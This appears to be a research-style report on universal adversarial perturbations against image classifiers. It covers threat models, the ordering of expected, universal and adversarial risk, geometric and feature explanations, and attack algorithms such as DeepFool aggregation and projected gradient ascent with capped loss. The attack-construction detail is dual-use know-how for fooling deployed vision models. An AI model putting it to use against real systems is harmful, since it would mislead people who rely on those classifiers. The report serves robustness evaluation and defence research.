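# Threat models for universal adversarial perturbations: what the attacker knows, how far pixels may change, and which inputs stay unseen

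## What a universal perturbation is and what a threat model must specify

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed pattern of small pixel changes that makes an image classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. Researchers have studied these patterns since 2016, mostly on neural networks that classify photographs, and have proposed many defences. How well a defence works depends on what the imagined attacker knows and may do. Security researchers call a statement of those assumptions a threat model.

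### From one image to all of them

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and assigns the image one label from a fixed set. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, each usually between 0 and 255. Developers train the classifier with a loss function, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each showing how fast the loss would rise or fall if one number, such as a pixel value or one of the model's internal weights, changed slightly. Training uses the slopes for the weights to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker can instead use the slopes for the pixels to change the image and raise the loss, without altering the weights.

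In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label they had chosen beforehand. With changes that people can hardly see, they made AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, one of their classifiers was still right 51% of the time under noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable, while its accuracy on the adversarial versions was zero.

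*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in a model's output, and gave a much faster method for finding such changes. Its perturbation is ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss and x is the image. Every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss's slope with respect to that value. The l-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value, is therefore ε. For example, if a model's score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values and every weight has size 0.01, moving each value by one unit in the direction that raises the score shifts it by about 1,505. Moving each value by one unit in a random direction shifts the score by only about 4, because most of the contributions cancel.

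Both methods produce a per-input perturbation, which the attacker computes for a particular image after seeing it. In the simplest models, though, the best perturbation hardly depends on the image. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s and raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. The best pattern for such a model depends only on the signs of the weights and on which digit the image shows, so two fixed patterns, one the negative of the other, are enough for the whole data set. An attacker limited to one of them could, for example, turn 3s into 7s, but the same pattern would make 7s look even more like 7s to the classifier. It was not obvious that a single pattern would work on nearly every image for a deep network with a thousand labels.

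### The definition, and a confusing δ

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist, and gave the definition that most later work repeats. Let μ be a distribution of images and k(x) the label that the classifier gives to image x. A vector v is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

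The first condition caps the size of the pattern under a chosen norm. The second requires the pattern to change the predicted label of a random image with probability at least 1 − δ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns with an l-infinity cap of ξ = 10 for images whose largest pixel value averages about 250. Across six networks, the patterns changed the label on 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a photograph collection used in much of this research. The researchers had not used any of those images to compute the patterns. To attack a new image, an attacker only has to add an existing pattern to it.

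Whether a perturbation counts as universal depends on the chosen δ. The pattern for the network VGG-16 changed 78.3% of labels, so it is universal at δ = 0.25 but not at δ = 0.2. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that the strictly correct name would be "(δ, ξ)-universal", though that name is not in common use.

Papers define the symbol δ inconsistently. In the formula, it is the share of images on which the attacker can tolerate failure, so a smaller δ means a stronger attack. But the next sentence of the original paper says δ quantifies "the desired fooling rate", and the paper's algorithm listing calls it the desired accuracy on perturbed samples. Later papers often reverse the formula's meaning. *AdaptGuard* (2023) requires a label change with probability at least δ, and *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial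 Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) uses δ for the misclassification rate that the attacker is trying to reach. This report uses δ in this last sense from here on, so δ = 0.75 means that the attacker aims to have three quarters of the images misclassified.

The definition is still in use, though its notation has changed. *CaptionFool* (2026), on attacks against image-captioning models, quotes it as the standard one. *UniAda* (2026) adapts it to driving systems that output a steering angle instead of a label, so the attacker looks for one pattern that pushes the predicted angle far from its original value on almost every frame.

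### Two ways of counting success

The true label appears nowhere in the 2016 definition. It compares the prediction after the perturbation with the prediction before it, and the share of images where the two differ is the fooling rate. The misclassification rate is the share of perturbed images whose label is wrong, including those that the classifier already had wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and an attacker then adds a universal perturbation to all of them:

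| Label before | Label after | Images | Fooled? | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | same, right | 18 | no | no |
| right | wrong | 62 | yes | yes |
| wrong | same, wrong | 12 | no | yes |
| wrong | different, still wrong | 5 | yes | yes |
| wrong | right | 3 | yes | no |

The fooling rate is 70% and the misclassification rate is 79%. The two can differ by at most the classifier's ordinary error rate, here 20%, so the choice between them matters mainly for less accurate models. Mummadi and colleagues report 77.57% accuracy for their undefended network on a 200-class part of ImageNet. If an attacker's target of δ = 0.75 is a misclassification rate, the network's ordinary errors already contribute more than 22 of the 75 percentage points.

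Attacks that aim for one particular wrong label need a third measure. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use the share of images from all other classes that the model assigns to the target class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten equally sized classes, they report a success rate of 93.3% and a remaining accuracy of 15.4%. These add up to more than 100% because the success rate excludes images from the target class, which stay correctly labelled under the attack and count towards accuracy.

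### What a threat model has to fix

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks in much the same way. For universal perturbations, it helps to divide the threat model further by stating separately what the attacker knows about the inputs and who moves first.

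The attacker's goal may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker chooses the label. A threat model must also specify what counts as wrong. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the true label as the reference, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the model's prediction before the perturbation was added. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) instead have the attacker maximise the average loss, and they note that this is a different objective from changing labels. A perturbation can raise the average loss a great deal by making the model confidently wrong on a few images while the rest keep their labels.

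Knowledge of the model has several parts, and a defender may reveal only some of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness at test time, and permission to query the model. An attacker who knows everything is usually called "white-box" and one who knows almost nothing "black-box", but authors disagree about what "everything" covers. Carlini and colleagues mean complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. NIST's general definition adds the training data, so an attacker who has the weights but not the training data counts as "gray-box", although its section on white-box evasion requires only architecture and parameters. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) defines white-box attacks by access to the target's "underlying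 training policy", which is much vaguer. Below, white-box access means that the attacker knows the full architecture and weights, and so can compute outputs, losses and gradients for any input.

A threat model must also specify which changes the attacker may make. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with no limits could corrupt the weights directly or replace the picture with a different one. Most papers therefore choose a way to measure the change and set a maximum. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses "threat model" to mean only these two choices. An l-infinity limit allows a small change to every pixel. With an adversarial patch, which Pérolat and colleagues also study, the attacker instead covers a small area of the picture with whatever they like and leaves the rest untouched.

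Universal and per-input attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the inputs, and threat models are often vague about this. The white-box attacker in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) picks the samples to attack, which is the per-input setting (the word "universal" in that title describes the defence). A universal attacker chooses a pattern without reference to any particular input, but may have other images to develop it with. Chaubey and colleagues call a method data-driven if it needs such images and data-independent if it does not. Sun and colleagues give their attacker a set of clean data but do not specify whether it may include the images under attack.

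The order of moves matters because whoever moves later can respond to the other side. If the defender trains a model first, the attacker can study it and tailor the pattern to the defence. If the attacker has to settle on a pattern first, the defender can train against it, which is much easier. Pérolat and colleagues model a third case, in which both sides choose at once. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) compares all three orders, but it uses "universal" in a different sense. Its adversary commits before the defender picks a network but may still tailor the change to each image, so the attack is universal across networks rather than across images.

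### The specification of Mummadi, Brox and Metzen

Mummadi and colleagues set out their threat model in an appendix of one paragraph. It is more careful than most, and it makes a good test case because each of its assumptions can be varied separately. In paraphrase:

1. The attacker knows the network's architecture and its weights.
2. The attacker can feed the model any input and observe the output and the gradient of the loss.
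3. The attacker may change every pixel in any way, but tries to keep the l-infinity norm of the change as small as possible.
4. For a universal perturbation the attacker has the same freedom over the pattern and the same wish to keep it small, but does not know the inputs that it will be added to.
5. The attacker does have data points from the same distribution as those future inputs.

The attacker's only limitation is having to choose the perturbation before seeing the inputs. The attacker knows the model's weights, and because the defence is a way of training, it is contained entirely in those weights. The attacker can therefore choose the perturbation with full knowledge of the defended model. Mummadi and colleagues think this is realistic for some physical attacks, such as a translucent sticker on a camera lens, which adds roughly the same pattern to every frame.

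The appendix says the norm should be small but sets no upper limit, and it doesn't give the number of samples. It also doesn't state the attacker's goal, so readers must infer it from the experiments. In the classification tests, the goal is any wrong label on 75% of images. In a test on street scenes, the goal is to make the model's output match a false scene of the attacker's choosing on 95% of pixels. The appendix doesn't mention the training data either, so by NIST's general definition this "white-box" attacker would be a gray-box one.

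A claim of robustness means nothing without a precisely stated threat model. Suppose a company announces that its classifier resists universal perturbations. If a critic makes the classifier fail with a pattern strong enough to blot out every picture, the company can object that the change was too large. If the critic then uses a faint pattern, the company can object that no real attacker would have had the weights. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. A stated threat model also limits what critics can claim. If a defender claims robustness up to a Euclidean norm of 1.5, an attack measured in some other norm may be worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim.

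NIST describes a history of defences that researchers tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. *Position* (2025) argues that the study of attacks on language models is in an even worse state, and that many defence evaluations still lack rigour.

Under the specification of Mummadi and colleagues, a claim of robustness is a number that others can try to lower. For their undefended CIFAR-10 network at δ = 0.75, the number is 14.9. They found one pattern that changes no pixel value by more than 14.9 out of 255 and makes the network mislabel at least three quarters of the test images. If someone reaches the same rate on the same terms with a smaller maximum change, the network is weaker than reported.

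## An attacker who must choose before seeing the inputs

A universal attacker must choose a pattern before seeing the inputs, which *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) treats as the main difference from a per-input attack. This restriction can never help the attacker, and how much it hurts depends on the classifier. Comparing average losses measures the disadvantage precisely.

### Three risks

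Suppose that an image x and its true label y come at random from some distribution. Write L(x, y) for the model's loss on that image and S for the set of perturbations open to the attacker. With an l-infinity budget of ε, S contains every pattern that changes no pixel value by more than ε. Mummadi and colleagues define three risks, where E means the average over the distribution:

- Expected risk: ρ_exp = E[ L(x, y) ]
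- Adversarial risk: ρ_adv = E[ max over v in S of L(x + v, y) ]
- Universal risk: ρ_uni = max over v in S of E[ L(x + v, y) ]

The last two formulas take a maximum and an average in opposite orders. The adversarial risk has the maximum inside the average, so the attacker picks a new v for every image. The universal risk has it outside, so the attacker must pick a single v that maximizes the average loss over all images. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, all three risks are misclassification rates.

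Provided that S includes the zero perturbation, the risks always satisfy

ρ_exp ≤ ρ_uni ≤ ρ_adv

The first inequality holds because a universal attacker may choose v = 0, which produces exactly the expected risk, so the worst v produces at least that much. The second holds because, on each image, the loss under any fixed v is at most the largest loss that any permitted perturbation could cause on that image. Averaging over all images shows that the average loss under v is at most ρ_adv. This is true of every v, including the worst one. The universal and adversarial risks are equal only if a single pattern is about as bad as possible for nearly every image.

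The ordering applies to the exact risks, which nobody can compute for a deep network. An attack algorithm may not find the worst perturbation, so it gives only a lower bound on the risk. A weak per-input attack can therefore produce fewer errors than a strong universal attack on the same model. In that case, adding the universal pattern to every image would have been a better per-input attack.

A universal attacker has a further difficulty because the average in ρ_uni covers images the attacker doesn't have. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), which studies attacks on neural networks that recover messages sent over a noisy channel, therefore defines one objective as the average over the whole distribution and another as the average over N samples. The attacker maximises the second and hopes the result carries over to the first.

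The universal risk also limits an attacker who attacks a single image but must choose the pattern before seeing it. Without any information about x, the expected loss from a pattern v is E[ L(x + v, y) ], and the largest value the attacker can achieve is ρ_uni. Choosing the pattern at random doesn't help, because the average expected loss over several patterns cannot exceed that of the best one.

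### Sharing one pattern among a known group

Between the per-input and universal attackers there is an intermediate one, who sees a group of s inputs but must add the same pattern to all of them. Mummadi and colleagues call this a "heap adversary". They use it in a training method, shared adversarial training, and certificates for batches of inputs rest on a similar idea. The corresponding risk is

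ρ_s = E[ max over v in S of (1/s) · Σ L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) ]

where the sum runs over the s inputs in the group and the average runs over random groups. With s = 1 this is the adversarial risk.

Merging two groups of size s into one of size 2s can never help the attacker. Whatever pattern the attacker picks for the merged group was already available for each half, and each half might have had a better one. The risk therefore falls, or at least doesn't rise, with each doubling:

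ρ_adv = ρ_1 ≥ ρ_2 ≥ ρ_4 ≥ … ≥ ρ_uni

Each risk in the chain is at least the universal risk ρ_uni, because the group attacker can ignore the inputs and use the best universal pattern, which achieves ρ_uni on average. For random groups, the risk also cannot rise when s grows by one. The average loss over s + 1 inputs equals the average over all the groups of s that leave one of them out. An attacker who can choose a separate pattern for each smaller group does at least as well as one who must use the same pattern for all s + 1 inputs.

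These statements about risk don't imply that the shared patterns work well as universal ones. A pattern tailored to eight known images may have little effect on a ninth. Mummadi and colleagues note that the smaller the group, the more its pattern overfits.

### Four inputs on a line

Take a classifier that outputs the sign of a single number x. The inputs are +1, +3, −1 and −3, each labelled with its own sign, and the attacker may shift an input by up to 4.

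A per-input attacker shifts the positive inputs down by 4 and the negative inputs up by 4. Every input changes sign, so the error is 100%. A universal attacker must use the same shift for all four inputs. Shifting down by 4 turns +1 into −3 and +3 into −1, which are both errors, but −1 and −3 stay negative and are still classified correctly. Shifting up by 4 flips only the two negative inputs, so the highest error a single shift can cause is 50%.

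If the attacker sees the inputs in pairs, the result depends on the pairing:

| Pairing | Error |
|---|---|
| {+1, +3} and {−1, −3} | 100% |
| {+1, −1} and {+3, −3} | 50% |
| {+1, −3} and {+3, −1} | 50% |

The average over the three pairings is 66.7%, between the other two attackers.

To consider larger groups, suppose that the four values are equally common in a large population and that groups form at random. The error is then 75% for pairs, slightly more than before because a pair can now contain the same value twice. It falls to 68.8% for groups of 4, 59.8% for groups of 16 and 55.0% for groups of 64. A random group rarely splits evenly between positive and negative, and an attacker who can see the group attacks whichever sign is in the majority. For groups of size s, the attacker's advantage over 50% shrinks roughly as 0.4/√s, so it falls slowly and never reaches zero.

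The example also shows why Mummadi and colleagues require each larger group in their chain to be the union of two smaller ones. If a fixed batch of four positive and four negative inputs is split into pairs with one of each sign, the error is 50%. Regrouping the same batch into one group of four positives and one of four negatives raises the error to 100%, although the groups are larger.

### More labels, and no 50% ceiling

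The ceiling in this example applies to all linear classifiers with two equally common classes. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out that such a classifier can be fooled on every input along a single direction if the attacker may choose the sign each time, but that a fixed vector fools it on only half of them. The 3s and 7s of Goodfellow and colleagues behaved the same way. The ceiling depends on linearity as well as the number of classes. If the two labels alternated in stripes along the line, a shift of one stripe would cause every input to be misclassified.

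With many classes, the attacker only needs to push every image into one class rather than swap labels, because only the images that belong to that class are then classified correctly. If the classes are equally common, the error is 90% for ten classes, 99.5% for 200 and 99.9% for 1,000.

Undefended networks fail in roughly this way even when the attacker doesn't target a particular label. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for the network GoogLeNet, with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The graph split into separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows pointed to a single label. They guessed that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Mummadi and colleagues tested an undefended network on 200 ImageNet classes, and it gave nearly all perturbed images the same wrong label.

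### Why a small pattern can work at all: the shape of the boundary

None of this explains why a small pattern can work on many images. The ordering of the risks would still hold if the universal risk were barely above the expected risk. Two random directions in a space with 150,528 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so one might expect a pattern that makes a model misclassify one photograph to have no effect on the next. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanations of per-input attacks based on linearity, high dimension or overfitting do not easily extend to patterns that don't depend on the image. It sorts the explanations that do address universal perturbations into geometric and feature-based ones, and describes the research as still in its infancy.

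The geometric explanation concerns the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's label changes. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label runs to the nearest point on this surface and meets it at a right angle. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as the random noise needed to fool the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise needs a Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of about 20,000 to fool the network on most ImageNet photographs. Their universal perturbation for the network CaffeNet fooled it on 85% of images with a norm of 2,000, about 4% of an average image's norm, while random noise of the same norm fooled it on 10%.

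They then checked whether the boundaries face in related directions. For many validation images, they computed the smallest label-changing perturbation, scaled it to length one and stacked the results in a matrix. The matrix's singular values show roughly how many independent directions are needed to describe the collection. These values fell much faster than they do for random vectors, so most of the perturbations lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the 100 leading directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of a separate set of images. That is almost four times the rate for ordinary noise, but less than half the rate for the optimised pattern.

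The 2017 analysis turns this observation into a theorem. It assumes that distances are rescaled so that every image lies one unit from a flat boundary, and that the perpendiculars to these boundaries all lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then there is a vector v of length at most √(e·m)/τ, where e ≈ 2.718, such that for all but a share τ of images, adding either v or −v changes the label. The proof draws v at random from the subspace. For each image, v or −v reaches far enough to cross the boundary with probability at least 1 − τ. The average share of images fooled is therefore at least 1 − τ, so some particular vector must fool at least that share.

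This theorem doesn't guarantee much in practice. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes has m = 999, so at τ = 0.2 the bound is about 261 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise needs a length of the order of √150,528, or 388, times that distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that m is typically even larger for deep networks. Under the theorem, the attacker also needs v for some images and −v for others.

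Curvature fills much of the gap. Picture an image one unit below a flat boundary. Moving sideways never crosses it. Now let the boundary bend down towards the image, so that at a sideways distance t it has dropped by 0.01t². A sideways step of 10 units reaches it, and so does a step of 10 units in the opposite direction. If the boundaries near most images bend towards them along the same directions, one vector can take most images across. The second theorem in the 2017 analysis makes this exact. Suppose that the boundary curves towards almost every image, with curvature at least κ, along most directions in an m-dimensional subspace. Then a single vector, with no choice of sign, of length at most

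√(2 ln(2/τ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of all but a share τ + β of the images, where β allows for directions that lack the curvature. The more sharply the boundary bends, the smaller the vector.

A simple boundary between two classes can't meet the condition for images on both sides, because if it bends towards the images on one side, it bends away from those on the other. With many classes, the boundary around a single dominant class could bend towards nearly all the other images, which fits the dominant labels described above.

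The main test used LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the point where the smallest perturbation reached the decision boundary. They averaged the curvature at these points to find the directions in which the boundary bends most. Along those directions, the boundary also bent towards validation images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation set, though they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by perpendiculars to the boundary fooled it on fewer images. The earlier optimisation algorithm did about as well as the vectors from the curved subspace, but needed at least 2,000 training images.

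This is good evidence, because the theory predicted that a random draw would work and it did, but it comes from a small network on small images. For ImageNet, the evidence is mainly pictures of cross-sections of CaffeNet's decision boundary, which is strongly curved along a universal perturbation and almost flat along random directions. The algorithm that produced the perturbation was not designed to look for curvature. This result is in some tension with the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that near-linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable, although their argument was about per-input attacks.

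### The pattern as a feature, and the image as noise

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, propose that trained networks have directions along which universal perturbations lie because they use those directions to recognise classes. They computed the most curved directions separately for each class. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding one such direction, a mild diamond striping, made the network classify a deer and most other images as "frog". When they plotted the frog score against the amount of striping, the curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score was therefore roughly the sum of two parts, one depending on the striping and the other on the rest of the image. A pattern that adds about the same amount to a class score for any image is close to a universal perturbation.

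Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along a limited number of directions. The network retained much of its accuracy when they kept the most curved directions, but not when they kept the same number of flat ones. Per-input attacks confined to a subspace also needed only small perturbations when the subspace contained the directions useful for classification. They concluded that any robustness gained by suppressing these directions must lower accuracy. That is too strong as a general rule about defences, since Mummadi and colleagues later raised their CIFAR-10 network's robustness to universal perturbations from 14.9 to 22.7 without losing any accuracy.

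In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) propose a rival explanation that does not involve boundaries. They suggest that a universal perturbation is itself a strong feature and that the image acts as noise added to it. They fed the network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded the scores for all classes each time. They then correlated the scores for the sum with those for the image and for the perturbation to see which it resembled more. To check this measure, they added together 1,000 random pairs of photographs. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph's scores also had the higher correlation with the sum's.

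For a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", the network's scores for the perturbed image followed its scores for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the original image's scores was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the scores more than the image did, but by a smaller margin. With per-input perturbations, the scores still resembled those of the original image even though the label changed, and the network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise. A per-input perturbation seems to work only with the image the attacker made it for.

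If images are just background, an attacker should be able to make a pattern from almost any pictures. Zhang and colleagues made targeted patterns for GoogLeNet from three unrelated photograph collections, and these sent between 58.9% and 60.0% of ImageNet test images to the target label. Patterns made from ImageNet's own training images did so for 59.9%. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background apparently has to resemble photographs, and "noise" is too loose a word for it.

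Sun and colleagues found a similar dominance inside the network. They measured the entropy of each layer's activations, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. Clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in early layers. In deep layers, the entropy of perturbed images was far lower than that of clean images, and close to that of the perturbation fed in alone. This finding is less independent of Zhang and colleagues' work than it looks, because Sun and colleagues made their perturbations with Zhang and colleagues' method, which maximises the score of the target class and so should produce some dominance by the target's features.

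Mummadi and colleagues also found that, on street scenes, per-input perturbations both added structure from the false target scene and weakened real structure, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal attacker doesn't know where the windowsills will be, and so can only add structure. The universal perturbations instead contained stronger patterns from the target scene, which made up for this limit. Even an attacker who knows all the inputs in a large group has the same limit, because one pattern cannot erase the details of many different pictures.

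In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) attribute a faint pattern's ability to outweigh a whole photograph to the networks' high sensitivity to high-frequency content, which is fine detail that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel. People pay little attention to such detail. In line with this, the universal perturbations that Mummadi and colleagues found for their undefended CIFAR-10 network looked like high-frequency noise.

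### What kind of feature

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested how much useful information universal perturbations carry. They gave each training image a random label, added a perturbation that pushed an existing network towards that label, and trained a new network on the result, so only the perturbations were related to the labels. On normal images from ten classes, the new network was 74.5% accurate after training with per-input perturbations and 23.2% accurate after training with universal ones. Guessing would give 10%. Universal perturbations therefore contain a small part of the real statistical signal that networks use to classify images.

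They also varied the number of images that shared each perturbation, which is the group size s from the chain of risks:

| Images sharing one perturbation | Percentage points above guessing | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 47.1 | 57.1% |
| 4 | 51.3 | 61.3% |
| 8 | 47.4 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 24.3 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 11.8 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 9.1 | 19.1% |

Most of the signal was gone by 32 images, but recognisable shapes, such as parts of a bird, became obvious only at around 64 or more. Universal patterns also kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them sideways, whereas per-input perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. An attacker who must cover many unknown images seems to keep a few robust, visible cues for the target class and lose most of the subtle ones.

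The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Zhang and colleagues stress that theirs doesn't depend on the shape of the boundary, but Jetley and colleagues had already found that the curved directions act as class features. The geometric explanation has the better test, since it led to the prediction that random draws from a particular subspace would work. The feature explanation explains more about how the patterns look and why unrelated photographs are enough to make them.

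Neither explanation shows why ordinary training produces such directions, but the directions do not appear to be inevitable. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) found that per-input perturbations for ordinary networks mostly lie in a small shared subspace, while those for adversarially trained networks, which learn from perturbed images, have no common direction. In Mummadi and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained networks also spread their errors over many more labels than the undefended network did. Most of the evidence for both explanations comes from undefended networks, and Mummadi and colleagues call for re-examining the link between vulnerable and useful directions on a defended model.

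## What full knowledge of the model gives the attacker

To find the worst universal perturbation, an attacker must search a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which way to change each value at every step, while one without them must calculate those directions on another model or estimate them from the target model's outputs.

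### What the weights include and what they leave out

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights, so they can run an exact copy in private. The model's owner can't see or limit their attempts.

An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't necessarily have its training images. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) separately assumes that the attacker can compute gradients through the target model and that the attacker has all of its training data. The attacker uses the weights to compute gradients and averages them over the images. Photographs from elsewhere can replace the training images, while an attacker who has only the training data can't compute the target's gradients but can train a similar model. Mummadi and colleagues assume only that the attacker has samples from the data distribution. Their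 CIFAR-10 attack used validation images, but their ImageNet attack used the training set.

An attacker who has all the classifier's weights also has any defence trained into them, but might not know that a separate filter has been placed in front of the classifier. Knowledge of a separate defence like this is a further assumption, which NIST includes in its general definition of a white-box attack.

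### Adding up the smallest pushes

The first algorithm for universal perturbations, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, goes through a set of images one at a time and adjusts a single pattern v:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If adding v already changes its label, move on.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r, in Euclidean norm, that changes the label of x + v + r.
4. Add r to v, then project the result back into the budget. For an l-infinity budget of ε, this means cutting any value above ε to ε and raising any value below −ε to −ε.
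5. Keep passing through the images until v changes the label on the desired share of them.

Step 3 uses the gradients. To find the push, the researchers used DeepFool, an earlier per-input attack that treats the network as linear near the current point. Suppose the current label's score exceeds a rival's by g, and w is the gradient of this gap. In a linear model, the shortest push that closes the gap is −g·w/‖w‖². DeepFool compares the pushes for different rivals, takes the shortest, and repeats the calculation until the label changes.

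Projection can undo much of a push. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the budget is 10 for each, and the current pattern is (9, −4). If the image needs a further push of (3, 1) to cross the boundary, the new pattern would be (12, −3), which projection cuts to (10, −3). Only (1, 1) of the push remains. If the boundary is flat, that covers 40% of the distance to it, so the image keeps its label. Each push also ends only just across a boundary, so a later push for another image can easily reverse its effect. The procedure is therefore not guaranteed to converge.

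The pattern depends on the order in which the attacker processes the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images in five ways and got five patterns for GoogLeNet that were almost perpendicular to one another. An attacker can thus make many different patterns for the same model, and a defender who learns to recognise one of them has not removed the weakness.

### Climbing the average loss

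Most later attacks instead maximise the average loss directly, by stochastic projected gradient ascent. "Stochastic" means that each step uses a random mini-batch of images rather than the whole collection. In the version that Mummadi and colleagues use, the attacker starts from a random pattern within the budget and repeats the update

v ← Π[ v + α · sign( (1/m) Σ ∇L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) ) ]

Here m is the number of images in the mini-batch, ∇L contains the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixel values, α is the step size, and Π is the projection into the budget. Suppose the slopes at one pixel value are +3, +1 and −2 for three images. Their average is positive, so the pattern's value there rises by α, even though this lowers the loss on the third image.

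On CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues took 200 steps with 16 images each. They shrank the steps during the search, with the step sizes adding up to four times the budget. With a budget of 15, for example, the first step moves each value by about 1.5 and the last by about 0.01. The early steps can move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, and the late ones make fine adjustments.

In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) compared ways of using the gradient to attack a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% accuracy, under a budget of 8. Plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.6%, and steps using only the sign of the gradient reduced it to 13.8%. Two other common optimisers, momentum and Adam, did about as well as the sign method.

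They also compared average-loss ascent with the older procedure on ImageNet. Both methods used the same 5,000 images, ten passes and a budget of 10:

| | Inception-V1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy after the older procedure | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy after average-loss ascent | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time for the older procedure | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time for average-loss ascent | 482 s | 953 s |

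Averaging is faster because each step needs only one gradient per image, and a graphics processor can handle a whole mini-batch at once. The gap in accuracy may partly reflect the limit of ten passes. When Hayes and Danezis ran the older procedure on ImageNet with the same budget and a larger training set, it made VGG-19 mislabel 82.3% of validation images. Their method, which trains a second network to generate patterns, reached 84.6%. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019) uses mini-batch ascent because it is efficient, has better convergence guarantees and had higher success rates in earlier comparisons.

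### When one image outweighs the rest

Maximising the average cross-entropy, the usual loss function, can go wrong because a few images can dominate the average. For one image, cross-entropy equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Suppose that an attacker is choosing between two patterns for ten images. Pattern A reduces p to about one in ten trillion on one image, for a loss of 30, but leaves it at 0.9 on the other nine. Pattern B reduces p to 0.1 on all ten and gives most of the remaining probability to a wrong label:

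| | Images mislabelled | Average loss | Average loss, capped at 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 1 of 10 | 3.09 | 0.26 |
| Pattern B | 10 of 10 | 2.30 | 1.61 |

An attacker who maximises the plain average picks A, though B is the better universal perturbation. Mummadi and colleagues call this a "winner-takes-all tendency" and correct it by replacing the loss L with min(L, κ), where κ = −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61. Once p falls below 0.2 for an image, the gradient of its capped loss is zero. That image then has no effect on the next step, which depends instead on images that the model still classifies correctly.

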